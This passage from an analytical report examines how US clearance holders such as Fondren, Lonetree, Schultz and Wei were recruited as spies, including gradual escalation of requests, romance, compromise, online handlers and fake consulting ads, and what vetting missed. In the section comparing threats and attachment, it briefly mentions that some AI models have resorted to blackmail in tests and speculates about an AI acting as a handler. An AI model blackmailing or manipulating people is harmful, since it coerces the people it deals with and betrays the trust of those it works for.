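The FBI found Kuo through another case. Its agents had searched the home of Chi Mak, an engineer in California who had passed information to China for decades, and found Lin's name and telephone numbers in his address books. The same numbers appeared on a list called "Tai's Friends" among Kuo's papers. Herbig writes that the FBI turned to Fondren only after it arrested Kuo at his house in February 2008. But the agent in charge of the case testified that the investigation of Fondren began in November 2005,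 and the August 2007 visit confirms that the FBI was interested in him before the arrest.

### How one request led to the next

In 1998 Kuo asked Fondren for an opinion, which a retired officer could lawfully sell. Had he asked Fondren to get a job at the Pentagon and copy from classified reports for a Chinese official, Fondren would have had to decide whether to become a spy. Later requests kept the same client, kind of paper and sort of fee, while other things changed one at a time. First the topics became more specific, then Fondren went back to work for the government, then the buyer became a Taiwanese general, and finally some of the text came from a classified computer. To refuse at any point, Fondren would have had to explain how the new paper differed from the one before.

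Kuo encouraged this by asking for less than he wanted. He testified that he and Fondren never agreed that Fondren would supply classified information, and that, to cultivate him slowly, he sometimes told Fondren he did not want any. Fondren could therefore add the secret passages himself without having agreed to supply them.

Fondren had taken money for years, under an arrangement described only as consulting, before any of the leaks that prosecutors alleged. Those early payments made it harder for him to stop. Once he had accepted undeclared cash while holding a clearance, he could not report Kuo without exposing himself, so Kuo did not need to threaten him.

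In Burkett's RASCLS list, the resemblance between requests would fall under commitment and the gifts under reciprocation. Herbig applies the same ideas to recruitment but cautions that a favour reliably produces some favour in return, though not reliably espionage. She also points out that Chinese officers began by asking Shriver for "political papers". Requests escalated similarly in the later online cases of Korbein Schultz, an Army analyst, and Jinchao Wei, a Navy sailor.

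Gradual commitment explains Bergersen's case less well. The documents he supplied progressed from unclassified to Secret, but he had already disclosed classified information aloud in March, a month before he brought the unclassified publications to Las Vegas. He also often took the initiative with Kuo. At the March dinner he asked Kuo to pass the information to Taiwanese officials and arrange for him to meet them. In July he raised the subject of part-ownership of the company and promised to steer business towards it. The prospect of a well-paid retirement may have influenced him more than the sequence of requests did. Herbig ranks money as his first motive, followed by a wish to please Kuo and a hope of advancement. Bergersen denied that money was the reason and blamed addictions to alcohol and gambling.

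### How much Fondren knew

Fondren hid a good deal, which he would have had no reason to do if he had drifted into a crime without noticing. He dropped direct contact with Lin when he joined the Pentagon and stopped declaring the income. When he gave Kuo a draft report on China's military, he said he hadn't wanted it mentioned on the telephone, adding, "Let people find out I did that, it will cost me my job." He warned Kuo about the FBI, and less than three months after the agents' visit he copied the passages that led to his conviction.

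He also had grounds to doubt the story about the general. He had met Lin and knew that Lin had connections in Beijing and was close to Kuo. He once wrote to Lin that "every nation" spies on every other. In the interview of 11 February 2008, before the agents told him that Lin worked for the Chinese government, he said he suspected Lin might belong to the Chinese army. Herbig thinks it unlikely that he believed his papers were going to Taiwan.

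But some evidence suggests that Fondren believed the buyer was a Taiwanese general. In a call that the FBI recorded in March 2007, he spoke of requests from Kuo's "friend in Taiwan, the General", and he had no known reason to pretend to Kuo at the time. The subjects of the papers wouldn't have exposed the lie, since a Taiwanese general would also want to know what American and Chinese officers were discussing. Prosecutors accepted that Fondren did not know Lin's exact position or see Lin's coded instructions to Kuo. Lin and Kuo also evidently thought they needed to give him a cover story.

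Fondren may have half believed in the general because it suited him to. His secrecy shows that he knew he was breaking rules, but not which country he thought he was helping. An agent who knows he is doing wrong can still be drawn in step by step if he can avoid asking the question that would force him to stop. The general let Fondren avoid that question, and selling to Taiwan was more comfortable than selling to China.

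The jury did not have to decide what Fondren believed about the buyer. Authorities considered the difference between Taiwan and China legally meaningless, The Washington Times (2009) reported. Fondren argued on appeal that he could not have communicated secrets to a general who did not exist. Faber answered that the general was a cover for Lin, who received the paper, and that the law required only that Fondren had reason to believe he was dealing with an agent of some foreign government.

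## Roy Rhodes, Clayton Lonetree and Benjamin Bishop: compromise and romance

Compromise, the C in MICE, relies on threats, which Kuo never had to use on Fondren. The usual bait is sex, but sex can also lead to love, which influences people differently. Soviet intelligence used a night with a woman to trap Roy Rhodes, an American sergeant at the Moscow embassy. Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard there in the 1980s, fell in love with a Soviet woman who introduced him to a KGB officer. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at US Pacific Command, disclosed secrets to a Chinese student he loved, though nobody has proved that she was working for a government.

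### A drinking party in Moscow

Rhodes, an Army master sergeant, worked as a mechanic at the embassy. A Naval Investigative Service booklet summarises his own description of how the Soviets recruited him in 1952. He went to a drinking party with his two Soviet mechanics and two Soviet women, and woke up the next morning with one of the women. Two weeks later she approached him with two men and introduced one as her brother. Rhodes, who had a wife and child in the United States, eventually agreed to cooperate.

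This summary includes no explicit threat. Rhodes's visitors may not have needed to make one, because he could work out what the woman might tell his wife or his commanding officer. But he also had an ordinary reason to cooperate, since the Soviets paid him between $2,500 and $3,000.

In return he told them about his earlier training in code work and about the habits of other people at the embassy. The code training is probably why the Soviets staged a party for a mechanic, and the information about his colleagues would have helped them choose whom to approach next.

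Rhodes broke off contact when he went home in 1953. By then Soviet officers had a stronger hold on him, since he had sold information as well as betrayed his wife. In Moscow they had been able to approach him whenever they liked, but to threaten him in the United States they would first have had to find him, while the FBI might be watching them.

Rhodes kept quiet for four years. Reino Hayhanen, a Soviet spy who defected, exposed him in 1957, and a court-martial convicted him. Moscow may not have given up on him in the meantime. StudyBuddy Pro's *United States v. Rhodes*, a case summary for law students, describes a message about Rhodes that one Soviet agent allegedly sent to another on film. The FBI found it in the recipient's home in New York, and prosecutors offered it as evidence, though Rhodes objected that it was hearsay.

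### Violetta Seina and "Uncle Sasha"

Lonetree joined the Marines in 1980 and guarded the Moscow embassy from September 1984 to March 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). People described him as a loner. He fell in love with Violetta Seina, who had worked at the embassy as a telephone operator and translator. Two military appeal courts state that he met her in a subway station, but *Sex-for-Secrets Scandal*, an encyclopedia article, says they met at the annual Marine ball in November 1985. The Marine Corps barred guards from close contact with Soviet citizens, so he was breaking a rule before anyone asked him for information.

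Seina soon introduced him to her "Uncle Sasha", a KGB officer named Aleksei Yefimov. At first, according to *Sex-for-Secrets Scandal*, the two men talked about Lonetree's home, his life in America and politics. Later Yefimov became his only link to Seina and carried letters, photographs and gifts between them. A handler who does this can apply pressure without compromising photographs, by delaying or stopping the letters. Lonetree would have known this, though neither appeal court describes Yefimov doing it.

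The Marine Corps, unaware of this, transferred Lonetree to the embassy in Vienna. According to *Moonlighting in Moscow?*, a 1987 press report, Yefimov introduced him there to a new contact, "George", who claimed to be a KGB general. The United States Court of Military Appeals, in *United States v. Lonetree* (1992), identifies George as a Soviet agent named Lyssov. The last step of the recruitment cycle is passing the agent to a new handler, and this succeeded with Lonetree even though the woman who had drawn him in was in another country.

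### What he gave, and his reasons

A court-martial convicted Lonetree on 13 counts in August 1987. According to the U.S. Navy-Marine Corps Court of Military Review in *United States v. Lonetree* (1990), he identified covert American intelligence agents to the Soviets by name, address, telephone number and photograph. He also gave them floor plans of the Moscow and Vienna embassies and lists of who worked in which office. Other counts covered conspiracy and his failure to report his contacts.

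*Sex-for-Secrets Scandal* reports that Lonetree was paid $1,800 for an old telephone book and floor plans, which suggests that some of the material was of little value. When a judge reconsidered his sentence in 1993, his lawyer produced documents indicating that the spying had done little harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lonetree, Embassy Guard Convicted of Espionage, Has Term Cut to 20 Years*. American officials had spoken to Yefimov, but the newspaper's *Comments From Agent 'Uncle Sasha' Not Disclosed* shows that the defence still had to ask the court for the relevant records. The defence had an interest in making the damage look small, and identifying covert officers is far more serious than handing over an old telephone book.

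At the trial, Lonetree's lawyer, William Kunstler, argued that his client was guilty only of falling in love and had passed useless documents in a clumsy attempt to become a double agent on his own initiative. Time quoted the prosecutor as answering, "To become a double agent, you must first become a spy."

The prosecutors also argued that Lonetree had admired the KGB for years. His eleventh-grade history teacher testified that Lonetree had covered a notebook with a swastika and antisemitic slogans. A roommate recalled him saying in 1983 and 1984 that he wished he had been a KGB agent, because the KGB was better than the CIA. In Vienna he defended both communism and fascism in an argument, and he paid for his own Russian lessons. The Court of Military Review accepted this as evidence against the claim that he had acted only out of love.

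The roommate's testimony is stronger evidence than Lonetree's Nazi slogans or his learning Russian, because it concerns the KGB itself and dates from before he reached Moscow. The slogans date from his school days and are weak evidence of why he helped the Soviet Union, and being in love with a Russian would have given him reason to learn the language. The court thought the KGB had judged him "philosophically and emotionally attuned" to a sexual relationship that would lead to espionage. If the court was right, the romance worked on someone who already found spying glamorous.

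### A confession at a Christmas party

By December 1986 the Soviets were pressing Lonetree for more information and wanted him to go to Moscow for training. On 14 December, at a Christmas party in Vienna, he approached a man he knew was an American intelligence officer and said he had become "deeply involved" with Soviet agents. One of the officer's colleagues met Lonetree six times over the next ten days, mostly at a hotel, and assured him that what he revealed would stay confidential. Lonetree handed over letters from Seina and identified Soviet officers in photographs. Another American agent confirmed part of his story by watching Lyssov appear at a meeting place Lonetree had named.

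On Christmas Eve the intelligence officers introduced Lonetree to naval investigators, who took him into custody. He later argued that the broken promise should have kept his confession out of court. The Court of Military Appeals disagreed, because the men who made the promise were neither his superiors nor law enforcement officers.

The court-martial sentenced Lonetree to 30 years. The general who reviewed the case cut this to 25 in exchange for Lonetree's help in assessing the damage, and later decisions reduced it to 15. He left prison after eight years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Embassy Guard Who Spied for Soviets Is Freed*.

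The Court of Military Appeals noted that Lonetree's crimes came to light only because he disclosed them. The spies in Project Slammer did not know how to come forward as he had, and the result of his disclosure was unlikely to encourage anyone else to try.

### The KGB visits that never took place

The accusations against the Marines in early 1987 went well beyond what the court-martial established. *The Marine Spy Scandal*, written at the height of the accusations, reported that guards had handed over the contents of burn bags, which hold secret papers awaiting destruction. It also reported the claim that they had lied about why alarms went off in the embassy's communications centre. The most alarming allegation was that Lonetree and Corporal Arnold Bracy had repeatedly let KGB officers roam the building at night.

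When the alarms went off, security staff in Moscow accepted the guards' explanation that they were false. *Moonlighting in Moscow?* reports that one official pointed out that the building was very old. Once investigators suspected the guards, the same alarms looked like evidence of intruders.

The allegation of night visits was based on a statement that Bracy withdrew. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that investigators could find nothing to corroborate it. In May 1987 a Marine general ordered Lonetree to stand trial but dropped 11 of the 24 charges, including the charge that he had let Soviet agents into the embassy (Moore, 1987, *Marine Ex-Guard at Embassy To Be Tried for Espionage*). The Navy also dropped its espionage accusations against Bracy. By 1991 investigators were convinced that the KGB's tour of the embassy had never happened, according to *Lonetree, US Marine Convicted of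 Spying Appeals*.

The false story may have helped draw CIA analysts' attention away from Ames, because a KGB team inside the embassy's communications centre would have been a plausible explanation for the loss of the sources he had betrayed.

### The student on Bishop's forms

Bishop held a Top Secret clearance with SCI access at Pacific Command. He was in love with a Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information, including nuclear war plans. He also disguised her identity on his foreign contact forms.

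Prosecutors did not charge her, and it is unproven that she worked for any intelligence service. She may have been collecting information for Chinese officers, as Kuo did, or she may equally have been a student who never passed on what her lover told her. Bishop's disclosures were illegal either way, because she had no right to the information.

The uncertainty affects what Bishop's case can teach about handlers. If she wasn't working for an intelligence service, he had no handler, and love led him to disclose secrets that no foreign officer had asked for. If she was working for Chinese officers, they got war plans without approaching him themselves.

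A happy romance need not leave a person open to coercion, so adjudicators would assess Bishop's mainly under the guideline on foreign influence. But that check depends on the person being willing to disclose the relationship. Bishop could have lost the relationship or his clearance if he had filled out the form honestly, and he disguised the woman's identity, which suggests that he understood this.

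### Whether threats and attachment work differently

On a first reading, the three cases support the CIA's advice to its officers not to coerce agents. Rhodes supplied some information for a few thousand dollars and stopped once he was out of reach. Lonetree kept meeting Soviet officers after leaving Moscow, and Bishop disclosed war plans under no known pressure.

| | Rhodes | Lonetree | Bishop |
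|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Embassy mechanic with code training | Embassy guard in Moscow and Vienna | Contractor at Pacific Command |
| What drew him in | A night with a Soviet woman, then a visit from her and two men | A love affair, then her "uncle" | Love for a Chinese graduate student |
| What he disclosed | His code training and colleagues' habits | Identities of covert agents; embassy floor plans | Information that included nuclear war plans |
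| How he dealt with his own side | Silence for four years | A voluntary confession | A disguised name on his forms |
| Who was behind the approach | Soviet intelligence | The KGB | Unproven |

The likely mechanism is that a threatened agent wants the relationship to end, while an agent who is attached to someone wants it to continue. The threatened agent hands over the least that will keep his secret safe and leaves when the threat can no longer reach him. The attached agent has a reason to disclose more, and he still has it after he moves. He may also hide the other person from investigators without being told to. The difference would matter if an AI were the handler, because some AI models have resorted to blackmail in tests.

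Three cases are weak support for this, however, partly because none is a pure example of compromise or romance. Rhodes took money, and no explicit threat appears in the Naval Investigative Service's summary. Lonetree also took money and admired the KGB, and he depended on an officer who could cut off his contact with Seina. Bishop may have had no handler.

What the men could disclose also depended on their jobs. A mechanic had little to give, however willing he was, whereas a contractor with SCI access could reveal war plans in a conversation. Romantic attachment also did not clearly keep a source involved longer than compromise did. If Lonetree met Seina in November 1985, his entire involvement with the Soviets lasted about 13 months, and Rhodes's, from 1952 to 1953, may have been just as long.

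Rhodes and Lonetree are most usefully compared at the point when each left Moscow, because Rhodes stopped spying and Lonetree did not. Their circumstances differed, though. Rhodes went home to his family, while Lonetree went to another foreign capital, where the KGB had an officer ready to meet him. If the Marine Corps had sent Lonetree back to the United States, he might have stopped writing to Seina and stopped spying.

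Relying on attachment was also risky for the KGB. Rhodes said nothing for four years, but Lonetree went to the Americans when the Soviets asked for too much, and he identified the officers he had met. A handler who relies on affection can ruin it by making the demands a blackmailer makes from the start.

The way cases come to light may distort the comparison further. Lists of spies omit men who reported a blackmail attempt, as well as men who spied under blackmail for decades without being caught. Reports of failed approaches would help by showing how often people refuse each method.

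Coercion seems to be uncommon among the known cases. Herbig does not list it among the leading motives of Americans who began spying after 1990, while ingratiation, the wish to please someone, is nearly level with disgruntlement in third place. Ingratiation covers more than romance. Bergersen's wish to please Kuo, who was only a friend, would also count.

Threats may be more useful for keeping an agent than for recruiting one. By Irvin's account, Delisle was already spying for Russia when his handler threatened his children. Rhodes, by contrast, faced pressure at the beginning, and nobody could apply it when he left.

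A more recent case also appears to involve attachment, and the two people did not have to be in the same country. David Slater, an Air Force civilian employee at US Strategic Command, held a Top Secret clearance with SCI access from about August 2021 to April 2022. Task & Purpose reported that he shared information about military targets and Russian capabilities in messages to someone the Justice Department called a purported Ukrainian woman. That description leaves open whether the person was Ukrainian or a woman.

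## Korbein Schultz and Jinchao Wei: recruited and directed online

Korbein Schultz, an Army sergeant, and Jinchao Wei, a sailor on the assault ship USS Essex, each sold military documents for more than a year to someone who had contacted him online in 2022. Both men held security clearances, and prosecutors describe no in-person meetings in either case. David Slater's correspondent had appeared to offer affection, while Schultz's handler posed as a business client and Wei's as a fellow ship enthusiast. Both handlers paid.

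### An essay for $200

Schultz was an intelligence analyst in an infantry battalion. According to the Justice Department, a supposed client from a geopolitical consulting firm contacted him through a freelance work site shortly after he received a Top Secret clearance with SCI access. The fullest record of what followed is the department's 2024 indictment, *United States of America v. Korbein Schultz*, which quotes many of the messages. Schultz later pleaded guilty to every charge in it, so it is stronger evidence than an ordinary accusation, though a plea does not confirm every date and quotation. Prosecutors call the client "Conspirator A" and describe them as a foreign national who claimed to live in Hong Kong.

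On 25 June 2022 the client asked Schultz what the United States could learn from Russia's war in Ukraine and how those lessons might help defend Taiwan. Anyone who followed the news could have attempted an answer. Schultz sent a draft on 6 July and received $200. Two days later Schultz himself proposed a long-term partnership.

| Date in 2022 | What the client wanted | What Schultz did |
|---|---|---|
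| 12 July | Material that was not publicly available; open sources would pay less | Kept working for the client |
| 26 to 27 July | Data on HIMARS, a mobile rocket launcher; more money for "internal-only" papers | Sent two documents, one fresh from a government computer |
| 2 to 4 August | Exclusive documents, ideally classified | Sent a restricted paper on command posts and photographs of a helicopter manual |
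| 7 to 9 August | A secure way to receive files | Sent pages on the F-22 fighter and the contents list of a missile manual |
| 22 to 25 August | Missile defence, satellites, forces in South Korea; classified papers on China | Downloaded about ten more documents |

James Fondren also began with opinion papers, but he wrote them for about seven years before the first leak that prosecutors alleged. Schultz went from the essay to an export-controlled manual in 29 days. He may have moved faster because he was eager from the start, and also because the client was frank about prices.

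Kuo had let Fondren infer from his fees which papers the buyer valued, but Schultz's client told him directly that classification mattered most and that any official marking raised the price. Even controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the government restricts but does not classify, would usually earn him $1,000 a document. When the client offered more for a paper if it proved to be classified, Schultz replied that he hoped it was, because he needed "to get my other BMW back!"

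Schultz earned slightly less than the listed prices. The indictment itemises 13 payments, from $200 to about $5,500, which add up to roughly $39,379. It gives the total as approximately 14 payments and $42,000, so one payment of about $2,600 may be missing from the itemised list. Schultz sent at least 92 sensitive documents, so he received no more than about $460 per document on average.

### Partners, bonuses and a new phone

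The client kept using business language after the work had become a crime, talking of clients to satisfy and work to plan for the following year. In May 2023, the client offered to meet Schultz at a Formula 1 race overseas and make him a "senior partner" with a signing bonus. Schultz answered, "Oh snap!" He had earlier talked about moving to Hong Kong to work for the client in person, and said he wished he could be the film spy Jason Bourne. Money was probably his main motive, but the client also offered a sort of promotion, and Schultz seems to have enjoyed the role.

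Along with the offers, the client told Schultz to keep their dealings secret by buying a new phone, opening an account on a foreign messaging application and destroying evidence. They agreed to describe the payments as "car customization".

In September 2022 the client suggested finding a "third partner". Schultz offered a friend, another Army analyst, who was assigned to Indo-Pacific Command, which would run any war over Taiwan. Schultz and the client gave the friend a codename and agreed to bring him in slowly. The friend sent Schultz a paper on the command's lessons from Ukraine, which the client dismissed as "too simple". Robert Hanssen had also helped the KGB spot a potential agent in 1991, but Schultz's client got this help without needing to enter the United States.

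As far as the charges show, the client never got the classified documents he or she kept asking for. The Justice Department's *U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Pleads Guilty to Charges of Conspiracy* describes the papers Schultz sent as sensitive and restricted but unclassified. They included the order for his unit's deployment to Eastern Europe. In March 2023 Schultz said that classified material was harder to find. He may have been unable to copy it safely, or more cautious than his messages suggested.

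On 10 August 2023 Schultz and the client discussed the arrests of two Navy sailors for passing information to Chinese intelligence. The sailors were almost certainly Wei and Petty Officer Wenheng Zhao, whose arrests the Justice Department had announced a week earlier. The client told Schultz they must be more careful. Schultz, who was deployed overseas, wrote in September that they could "start back working!" when he returned, and he took another $4,500 in October. Officers arrested him in March 2024. He pleaded guilty that August, and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to 84 months in prison.

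### "Big Brother Andy"

Wei was born in China, went to high school in the United States and joined the Navy. According to KPBS's *San Diego sailor sentenced after spying for China* (2026), a Chinese intelligence officer first approached him in February 2022, when Wei was about to report to the Essex. The officer contacted him on a Chinese social media site, claiming to be a warship enthusiast who worked for the state-owned China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation.

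The officer's opening request to Wei was much less innocent than Schultz's essay. He offered Wei $500 to walk the pier and report which ships were there. On 22 February, eight days after the first contact, Wei told a friend in the Navy that the man was "extremely suspicious" and that this was "quite obviously" espionage. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years for Spying*, the friend suggested deleting the contact, and the following day Wei moved the conversation to an encrypted application that he thought was safer.

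The Coronado Times' *U.S. Navy Sailor in San Diego Charged with Spying for China*, which follows the indictment date by date, reports that Wei had also warned the officer that such work would count as spying and could harm his pending application for American citizenship. An honest stranger would have apologised and stopped asking. The officer continued, and Wei sent photographs of the Essex on 13 March. In April he gave the current locations of several amphibious ships, which was close to the pier-walking he had called espionage. In May he listed the Essex's weapons and what he thought was its weak spot.

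Wei's first recorded payment came on 18 May, about two months after the photographs. On 5 June he sent about 30 technical manuals, and five days later he received $5,000. The officer told him that at least ten of the manuals were useful. This feedback gave Wei a reason to keep searching. In November, without any recorded request, he offered to pass on what he would learn in specialised fire training.

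By then the officer had asked for the number and training of Marines in an international exercise. Wei had sent 26 more manuals and a description of where the crew slept and where the weapons were. In January 2023 the officer wanted blueprints of changes to the flight deck, which Wei was to film with his phone.

Wei called the officer "Big Brother Andy". The officer's offers grew more generous, and in January 2023 they included a trip to China for Wei and his mother so that the two men could meet. CBS News' *Former U.S. Navy sailor gets more than 16 years for selling secrets* quotes a letter to the judge in which Wei said he had considered the officer a friend and blamed "introversion and loneliness" for clouding his judgement. As a convicted man asking for mercy, Wei had reason to stress loneliness over greed, but the nickname and his willingness to work for two months before any recorded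 payment fit the letter.

For security, the officer also had Wei use several encrypted applications, delete messages and accounts, and leave files in digital "dead drops" that vanished after 72 hours. He gave Wei a new computer and phone. Yet Wei had to send him photographs of receipts he had written by hand in order to be paid. The officer may have needed the receipts to account for the money to his own service. They would also have given him proof that Wei had sold the material, which he could have used to threaten Wei if the friendship failed. Nothing in the published evidence suggests that he made such a threat.

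### What the jury had to decide

Wei went to trial in August 2025. His lawyer, Sean Jones, argued that the remark about espionage concerned one request, which Wei had refused, and that the officer then reassured him about the rest. According to the Times of San Diego (2025), Jones said Wei believed he was talking to an academic interested in military ships. Both sides agreed that Wei had no political motive. The prosecutor, Adam Barry, thought Wei did it for money, while Jones pointed out that Wei had never asked to be paid.

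The defence had a point about the friendly cover, which gave Wei a more comfortable way to think about the work, but the cover could not explain his later behaviour. He had searched online for the case of another sailor who had been convicted and had read the Justice Department's press release on it. After his arrest, agents asked him how he would describe what he had been doing, and he answered, "espionage". The jury deliberated for a day and convicted him on six counts, including espionage, but acquitted him of naturalisation fraud.

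The lawyers also disputed how much the material mattered. Jones described the manuals as outdated and the ship as broken and obsolete, and said none of the documents was technically classified. Prosecutors said the information could help an enemy target or sabotage ships. The buyer's judgement was somewhere between the two, since he paid for a batch of about 30 manuals and confirmed that at least ten were useful.

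Judge Marilyn Huff put Wei's total pay at $12,816.59, consistent with the prosecutors' "more than $12,000" and the $10,000 to $15,000 reported when he was charged. He had sold about 60 manuals. In January 2026 she sentenced him to 16 years and eight months. Courthouse News' *US Navy sailor sentenced for spying for China* reports that prosecutors had asked for 22 years and the defence for 30 months, because Zhao had received about that much. Zhao, however, had pleaded guilty to conspiracy and bribery, while a jury had convicted Wei of espionage.

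### What vetting had concluded

Investigators and adjudicators had found Schultz eligible for Top Secret material. The Army made him a custodian of classified documents and had him train other soldiers in handling them. The client appeared shortly after Schultz got his clearance, so the investigators could not have found the relationship. In or around February 2023, Schultz signed a memorandum accepting that he must report within 24 hours any unauthorised person who sought classified information from him. The client was such a person and had paid him about $20,400 by the end of January. In February the two were planning how to communicate during his deployment.

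Less is public about Wei. Prosecutors say he held a clearance, but their releases don't include its level or date. His citizenship application was open when the officer approached him, so a second set of officials had reason to ask about his conduct. The Navy had also trained him to recognise recruitment by foreign governments, and he recognised it within eight days, but he told a friend instead of an investigator.

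Most of what the two men are known to have sold was unclassified, so they did not need their clearances for it. Many of the papers did carry export-control warnings. The buyers got a lot of this material at low prices, and also asked Schultz for classified documents.

### Dickson Yeo's search for people in difficulty

Handlers' messages to agents contain little about the people a recruiter considered and passed over. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean academic, provided some of that information when he pleaded guilty in Washington in July 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of a foreign power. In the statement of facts he accepted with his plea, he described working for Chinese intelligence and looking for Americans who would write reports.

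Yeo found many of his targets on a professional networking site. Its algorithm suggested new contacts, and he checked them almost every day, which he said felt almost like an addiction. In 2018 he posted advertisements for a fake consulting company and received more than 400 résumés, about 90 per cent of them from American military and government personnel with clearances. The applicants, who were looking for ordinary work, had identified themselves to him as possible recruits.

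Yeo's handlers then told him to find out whether a person was unhappy at work, was short of money, had children to support and got on well with him. One man he persuaded to write for him, a civilian who worked with the Air Force on the F-35B aircraft, had confided that he had money troubles. Another, at the State Department, was short of money and unhappy in his job. Yeo also paid an Army officer at the Pentagon for a paper on the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, and he was on his way to ask that officer for classified information when the authorities stopped him in November 2019. He was sentenced to 14 months in prison.

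Yeo's questions cover money and ego in the MICE list, and his interest in rapport is closer to Burkett's principle of liking. Adjudicators also look for debt, but not for discontent at work, which a person can mention to a friendly consultant without breaking any rule. Yeo gave his account as a defendant cooperating on his plea, and it describes the people who replied, not how many targets ignored or reported him.

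### Who was at the other end

A spy directed online can seldom check who is reading their messages, and an AI-run persona would be just as hard to check. The FBI can also exploit this uncertainty. In 2009 its agent posed as a Cuban officer to Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, so what he told them is evidence of the bureau's methods, not Cuba's. Any case built on an undercover officer can establish what a suspect was willing to do, but not how a real service recruits.

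Prosecutors showed the jury photographs and identity documents of the Chinese intelligence officer who handled Wei online. The evidence that Schultz's client worked for Chinese intelligence is weaker. The Justice Department calls the client "likely connected to the Chinese government" and says that Schultz suspected as much, but it has not publicly identified an intelligence officer. Still, the client was a foreign national who received export-controlled manuals, so the case was not an FBI sting.

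Unlike Kuo, who falsely told Bergersen that his secrets were for Taiwan, Schultz's and Wei's handlers hid little about which country was involved. Wei's handler said he worked for a Chinese state company. The handlers did hide their ties to an intelligence service and their purpose, but Schultz and Wei guessed both.

Wei's is the clearest case of this kind to end in a sentence in 2026. Officials told CBS News that such "virtual espionage" is a growing threat, and the broadcaster reports that another Navy petty officer was first contacted in a stock-trading chat group. Courthouse News reports that Zhao dealt with the same intelligence officer as Wei, although prosecutors would not say in 2023 whether the cases were related. If the report is right, one officer was directing two sailors at different California bases at about the same time, which would have been much harder in person.

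### Cunliffe and the price of distance

*Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage* (Cunliffe, 2023), an academic study of spies' working methods, considers how American and British officers might recruit people inside Russia and China. Cunliffe argues that trust grows best face to face, but that meetings are usually the most dangerous part of an operation. The internet helps officers spot and assess potential sources. Social media can yield details that once took weeks or months of meetings to learn, and stolen databases contain information people would never post. British intelligence looked for possible sources in leaked files from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs.

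The hardest step comes next. In a heavily watched country, an officer can justify a risky approach only if he already somewhat trusts the target, who may be bait planted by the local security service. But he cannot build that trust without a safe means of contact. Cunliffe calls this the tradecraft paradox and expects it to severely limit online recruitment in Moscow and Beijing.

The risks of making contact hardly constrained the people who recruited Schultz and Wei. If Schultz had been a dangle, his client would have lost $200 and an online identity, so the client could begin without trusting him and decide after each delivery whether to continue. Cunliffe's argument depends on the danger to the target and to the operation if a local security service notices the contact. An officer writing from abroad to an American can accept more of that danger because almost all of it falls on the American.

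The published evidence does not show how the handlers chose Schultz and Wei, though in Schultz's case a profile on a freelance site may have been enough. China in effect had a target list in the vetting records that its hackers copied from the Office of Personnel Management, in a breach that Cunliffe dates to 2014. A former American counterintelligence chief called the records a detailed roster of people with access to classified information. But Schultz and Wei were in their early or mid-teens at the time of the breach, so the records cannot have listed them as cleared employees.

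Working at a distance left a great deal of evidence, despite encryption and vanishing files. Prosecutors could date Schultz's downloads and payments almost to the day, and at Wei's trial they produced phone conversations, audio messages and receipts. Ana Montes, by contrast, memorised what she read and usually spoke to her handlers in restaurants. Some of Wei's most damaging words, about what was "quite obviously" espionage, were in a message he sent to a friend before he had a handler to advise him against it.

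Wei's lawyers said the government watched him for a year before it intervened. If so, investigators could have learned which parts of an American warship interested China and what China already knew. The two operations together cost the buyers about $55,000, slightly more than the most Ames collected at a single lunch. The evidence included the officer's photograph and identity papers, but the officer was not in the San Diego courtroom, and the judge could send only Wei to prison.

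## What the cases share and what vetting missed

As far as prosecutors have said, Korbein Schultz never met his handler, while Ana Montes met hers in restaurants every two or three weeks for more than a decade. The table compares these two cases with eleven others, two of which are new to this report. Harold Nicholson was a CIA officer who sold secrets to Russia in the 1990s, and Christopher Cooke was an Air Force missile officer who went to the Soviet embassy in 1980 and 1981. The table leaves out Benjamin Bishop because nobody has proved that the woman he confided in worked for a foreign service.

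The pace column gives the time from first contact to the first leak, followed by the length of the whole affair. Where the first leak has no public date, the column measures the first interval to the person's agreement or first paid job application. Hanssen's dates include an earlier period of spying for Soviet military intelligence, which he began in 1979, six years before he wrote to the KGB.

| Person | Who moved first, and when | Main motive | Channel | Pace | Payment | What vetting saw | What exposed the person |
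|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montes | A fellow student; before the DIA cleared her | Ideology | Restaurants, coded radio | Under a year; about 16 years | Expenses at most | False degree claim, an old lie, a passed polygraph | FBI search, DIA tip |
| Myers | A Cuban official; before clearance | Ideology | Home visit, secret trip | About six months; until he retired in 2007 | Little beyond expenses | Nothing public | Admissions to an undercover FBI agent |
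| Shriver | Chinese officers, by advertisement; never cleared | Money | About 20 meetings | About a year; six years | $70,000 | False answers on foreign contacts | CIA screening or an earlier lead |
| Ames | Himself; after two decades at the CIA | Money | Lunches, dead drops, meetings abroad | Same day; almost nine years | $1.8 million by 1989, then more | Unexplained wealth, doubtful polygraphs | Deposits that matched his meetings |
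| Hanssen | Himself; three years after clearance | Money, standing | Letters, diskettes, dead drops | Same day; 1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001 | Over $600,000 | Nothing public | The KGB's file on him |
| Nicholson | Unclear; after 13 years at the CIA | Money | Meetings in Asia, postcards | Unknown; about two and a half years | Over $100,000 | Polygraph scores that suggested deception | Polygraph, then travel and bank records |
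| Fondren | Kuo, a friend; between two cleared jobs | Money | Email, telephone, meetings | About seven years; eleven years | $350 to $1,500 a paper | Nothing public | FBI inquiry linked to Kuo |
| Bergersen | Kuo, at a party; after clearance | Money, a future job | Dinners, trips, car rides | About a year; until early 2008 | Banknotes, poker money, shows | Nothing public | FBI surveillance of Kuo |
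| Rhodes | Soviet women and two men; while at the embassy | Compromise, money | Meetings in Moscow | Weeks; about a year | $2,500 to $3,000 | Nothing public | A Soviet defector |
| Lonetree | A Soviet woman; while at the embassy | Love, admiration for the KGB | Meetings, letters | Unknown; perhaps 13 months | $1,800 reported | Nothing public | His own confession |
| Schultz | An online client; soon after clearance | Money | Freelance site, messaging apps | About a month; 16 months | About $42,000 | Nothing before the contact | Not public |
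| Wei | An online officer; clearance date not public | Money, friendship | Social media, encrypted apps | About a month; 18 months | About $12,800 | Nothing public | Not public |
| Cooke | Himself; while on a missile crew | Never established | Calls and visits to the embassy | Unknown; about six months | None recorded | Nothing public | Reports of his embassy visits |

A routine security check exposed Nicholson and may have exposed Shriver. Most of the others came to light in ways unrelated to their clearances, such as a defector's testimony or the FBI's interest in Kuo.

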